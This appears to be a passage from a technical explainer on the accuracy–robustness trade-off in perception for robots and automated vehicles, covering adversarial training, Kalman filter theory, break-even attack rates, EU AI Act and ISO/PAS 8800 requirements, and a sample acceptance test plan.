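*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that adversarially fine-tuning the part of such a model that processes images substantially reduced failures under patch attacks in simulation. Without an attack, the failure rate rose from 14.1% to 17.9% on one group of tasks and from 12.0% to 17.3% on another. The increase given in the text is only 1.6 points, so if that is an average over all four groups, failures on the other two must have fallen slightly.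 This loss is much smaller than the 2021 losses, and the test measured completed tasks rather than accuracy.

The order and pace of training also matter in robot control. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) began with clean training and then added perturbations. Raising the probability of perturbations at a fixed pace reduced the robot's performance under normal conditions, but adjusting that probability to the robot's current performance avoided most of the loss.

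Detecting attacks is an alternative to robust training. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defense that intervenes only when it detects an attack. Under four patch attacks, it raised task success rates from 0–7% to 42–75%. Without an attack, success rates changed by at most 3 percentage points, about what chance would produce in 100 trials. Attackers could target this detector, as they could the consistency check between two vision models.

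### The same trade-off in control theory

A robot usually combines each camera measurement with a prediction based on its previous position and speed. The standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, which chooses the weight K of the measurement to make the average error as small as possible. In a single step, with independent errors:

```
estimate        =  (1 − K) · prediction  +  K · measurement
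error variance  =  (1 − K)² · variance of the prediction  +  K² · variance of the measurement
```

Suppose both variances are 1 in clear weather, and rain raises the camera's variance to 4 (invented values).

| Weight K | Error variance, clear weather | Error variance, rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (best for clear weather) | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

Giving the camera less weight makes the estimate slightly worse in clear weather and much better in rain. Ignoring the camera entirely would make the filter insensitive to rain, but not very useful.

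In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) proved that this conflict is unavoidable for a class of filters. The less average error a designer accepts, the more sensitive even the best filter is to a change in camera noise. The proof assumes that the system moves according to linear equations, that all noise is normally distributed and that K stays fixed. Robustness here means that the error grows slowly when the noise changes, so the result applies more to bad weather than to worst-case changes to pixels. The trade-off also appeared in simulations with camera errors that were not normally distributed, and in how closely a vehicle followed its route.

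Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, studied an attacker who changes the measurements directly, within an ℓ2 budget. When the filter estimates a single quantity:

```
worst squared error  =  ( |error without attack|  +  ε · size of the filter's weights )²
```

Large weights therefore make a filter more vulnerable to attack, and a filter needs them when the measurements barely reflect the quantity it estimates. For example, a robot that measures only its position might estimate its speed from two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart. It divides the difference by 0.1, so an attack that shifts one reading by 5 cm changes the estimated speed by 0.5 m/s. In their simulations, the trade-off became steeper as the system became harder to observe. Besides changing the training, designers could add a sensor that measures speed directly, which should reduce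 the trade-off.

Their theory also covers only linear systems with normally distributed noise, but a small neural network trained for the same task had roughly the same trade-off as the linear filter. The Kalman filter was the most accurate without sensor drift. When they simulated a drifting sensor, the robust filter did substantially better than the Kalman filter, so robustness to a worst case can help even when nobody is attacking.

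### Equal errors with unequal harm

A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking comfortably at 3 m/s² needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 m to stop. If its detector misses a pedestrian 30 m ahead, the car is already too close to stop at that rate, whereas missing a parked car on the other side of the road has no effect. A recall score counts each as one missed object, and ordinary training penalises them in much the same way.

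Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a detector on the consequences of its errors:

1. The detector processes images in the CARLA simulator, and a simple controller accelerates or brakes according to what it finds.
2. A set of rules scores the drive. A collision adds the square of the car's speed, so hitting something at 10 m/s counts four times as much as at 5 m/s. Driving too close adds the missing distance. Needless braking and lack of progress also add to the score.
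3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the detector, using the violations that followed from its wrong detections.

They compared this with rewarding correct detections alone and with a mixture of the two. All training took place in clear weather.

| Reward based on | Violations, clear | Violations, fog | Accuracy on objects ahead, clear | Accuracy on other objects, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 105.6 | 479.3 | 54% | 66% |
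| Rule violations | 76.5 | 129.4 | 84% | 58% |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 78% | 68% |

The detector trained on violations alone recognised fewer of the other objects, yet the car drove more safely. The safety gain only holds for the hazards in the rules, which covered objects in the car's own lane. A pedestrian about to step into the road from the side wouldn't have counted. The total score adds squared speeds to distances, so its size has no direct meaning. Fan and colleagues didn't test attacks, and nobody has yet shown that a detector trained this way is also harder to fool.

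### The attack rate at which a robust model becomes safer

Let q be the share of encounters in which someone attacks the system. An encounter could be one approach to a stop sign. The expected failure rate is:

```
failure rate  =  (1 − q) · clean error  +  q · error under attack
```

As a hypothetical example, suppose an ordinary model fails in 2% of clean encounters and 95% of attacked ones, while a robust model fails in 6% of clean encounters and 40% of attacked ones.

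| Share of encounters attacked | Ordinary model fails | Robust model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| 6.8% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 20.6% | 12.8% |

The two models are equally safe when:

```
q  =  extra clean error / ( extra clean error + error avoided under attack )
   =  4 / (4 + 55)
   =  6.8%
```

The ordinary model fails less often than the adversarially trained one when fewer than about one in 15 encounters is an attack. If better training reduced the adversarially trained model's extra clean error from 4 points to 0.5, the break-even attack rate would fall to 0.9%. When attacks are rare, even a small loss of clean accuracy can therefore determine which model fails less often.

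By the same formula, the ResNet-50 in the 2022 gesture task has a break-even attack rate of about 25%. The rate is about 5.5% when the robust ViT-Large is compared with the best ordinary network. These values are rough because the clean and attacked figures come from different images, but they show how much the newer methods helped. For UniAD with MA2T, the average planning error breaks even at an attack rate of about 21%. Few robots or vehicles are likely to face attacks that often, so if every failure does the same harm, the scepticism of Lechner and colleagues is reasonable for most of these models.

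However, an attacker can choose when and where to cause an error. A random error might happen on an empty road, but an attacker can put a patch on a stop sign at a busy junction. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm on average as a random one, avoiding it counts ten times as much, and the break-even rate in the example falls to 4 / (4 + 550) = 0.7%.

The attack rate isn't fixed either. If thousands of vehicles run the same network, one published patch could work on all of them, and the rate could rise suddenly. Attackers can also switch to a method outside the training budget, which would leave the robust model with its extra clean errors and little benefit. A patch stays in view for every frame of an approach, while many clean errors last only a frame or two. Counting failures per encounter, as here, accounts for this difference in duration, but error rates per image don't.

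### What the EU AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. They must also protect the system against attempts to manipulate it, including, where appropriate, adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical targets. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and risks, and the Act leaves the technical detail largely to standards and benchmarks.

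Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. They remain under the EU's vehicle approval rules, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it adds to those rules. For robots whose AI is a safety component and which need an outside safety assessment, the Act originally set a start date of August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028. Either way, the article doesn't yet bind the makers of these robots as of December 2026.

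ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. It supplements two existing standards, on faults in a vehicle's electronics and on hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. A manufacturer starts from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle, derives requirements for the AI component, and presents evidence that the component meets them. Robustness is one of the properties to consider, but the specification sets no minimum accuracy or robust accuracy, so the manufacturer has to choose the numbers and justify them. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity.

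### Two acceptance thresholds and a test plan

A team can derive its numbers from what the vehicle has to do. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, judge a detector by whether it recognises a stop sign before the vehicle reaches its stopping distance. With speed in km/h, a reaction time in seconds and f for the grip of the road:

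```
stopping distance  =  speed × reaction time / 3.6  +  speed² / (250 × f)

48.3 km/h, 1 second, dry (f = 0.75):    13.4 + 12.4  =  25.8 m
48.3 km/h, 1 second, wet (f = 0.25):    13.4 + 37.3  =  50.7 m
```

Recognising the sign at 30 m is soon enough on a dry road but too late on a wet one. Vassilev and colleagues stress that the required confidence also depends on the manoeuvre, and that a warehouse robot may need less confidence than a car.

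Suppose the team decides that the vehicle may recognise the sign too late in at most 0.2% of approaches, and assumes that someone attacks 0.5% of them. (All the targets here are invented.) It could then set these thresholds:

```
clean approaches:       at most 0.1% too late
attacked approaches:    at most 20% too late

total  =  0.995 × 0.1%  +  0.005 × 20%  =  0.2%
```

The assumed attack rate is a guess, so a margin makes sense. Lowering the second threshold to 10% would keep the total within 0.2% even if the attack rate doubled to 1%. The test plan could look like this:

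1. Write down the operating conditions and the threat model, including speed, weather, cameras, and whether the attacker can change every pixel or only print a patch.
2. Test the ordinary and the robust model on the same held-out recordings, with and without attacks. The attacks should include at least one designed for the finished model. Earlier detectors looked robust until someone changed the size of the attack steps.
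3. Repeat all four combinations in a closed-loop simulator. *AD²* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for end-to-end driving systems.
4. Repeat a smaller number of tests on a closed track, with printed patches and real weather.
5. Test again after every change to the network, the cameras or the known attacks.

Checking the clean threshold takes far more tests than checking the attacked one. To show with 95% confidence that the clean failure rate is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 approaches without a failure. To show that the failure rate under attack is below 10%, it needs only 29 failure-free approaches for each type of attack. Both counts assume independent approaches, so 3,000 runs past the same sign in the same light would prove much less.

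If no model meets both thresholds, the team can train with a bound on the clean loss, which can target the clean threshold more directly. The team can also change the system around the model. On the wet road, slowing from 48 to 32 km/h brings the stopping distance back to about 26 m. A detector that recognises signs too late for 48 km/h may then be good enough, with or without an attack.
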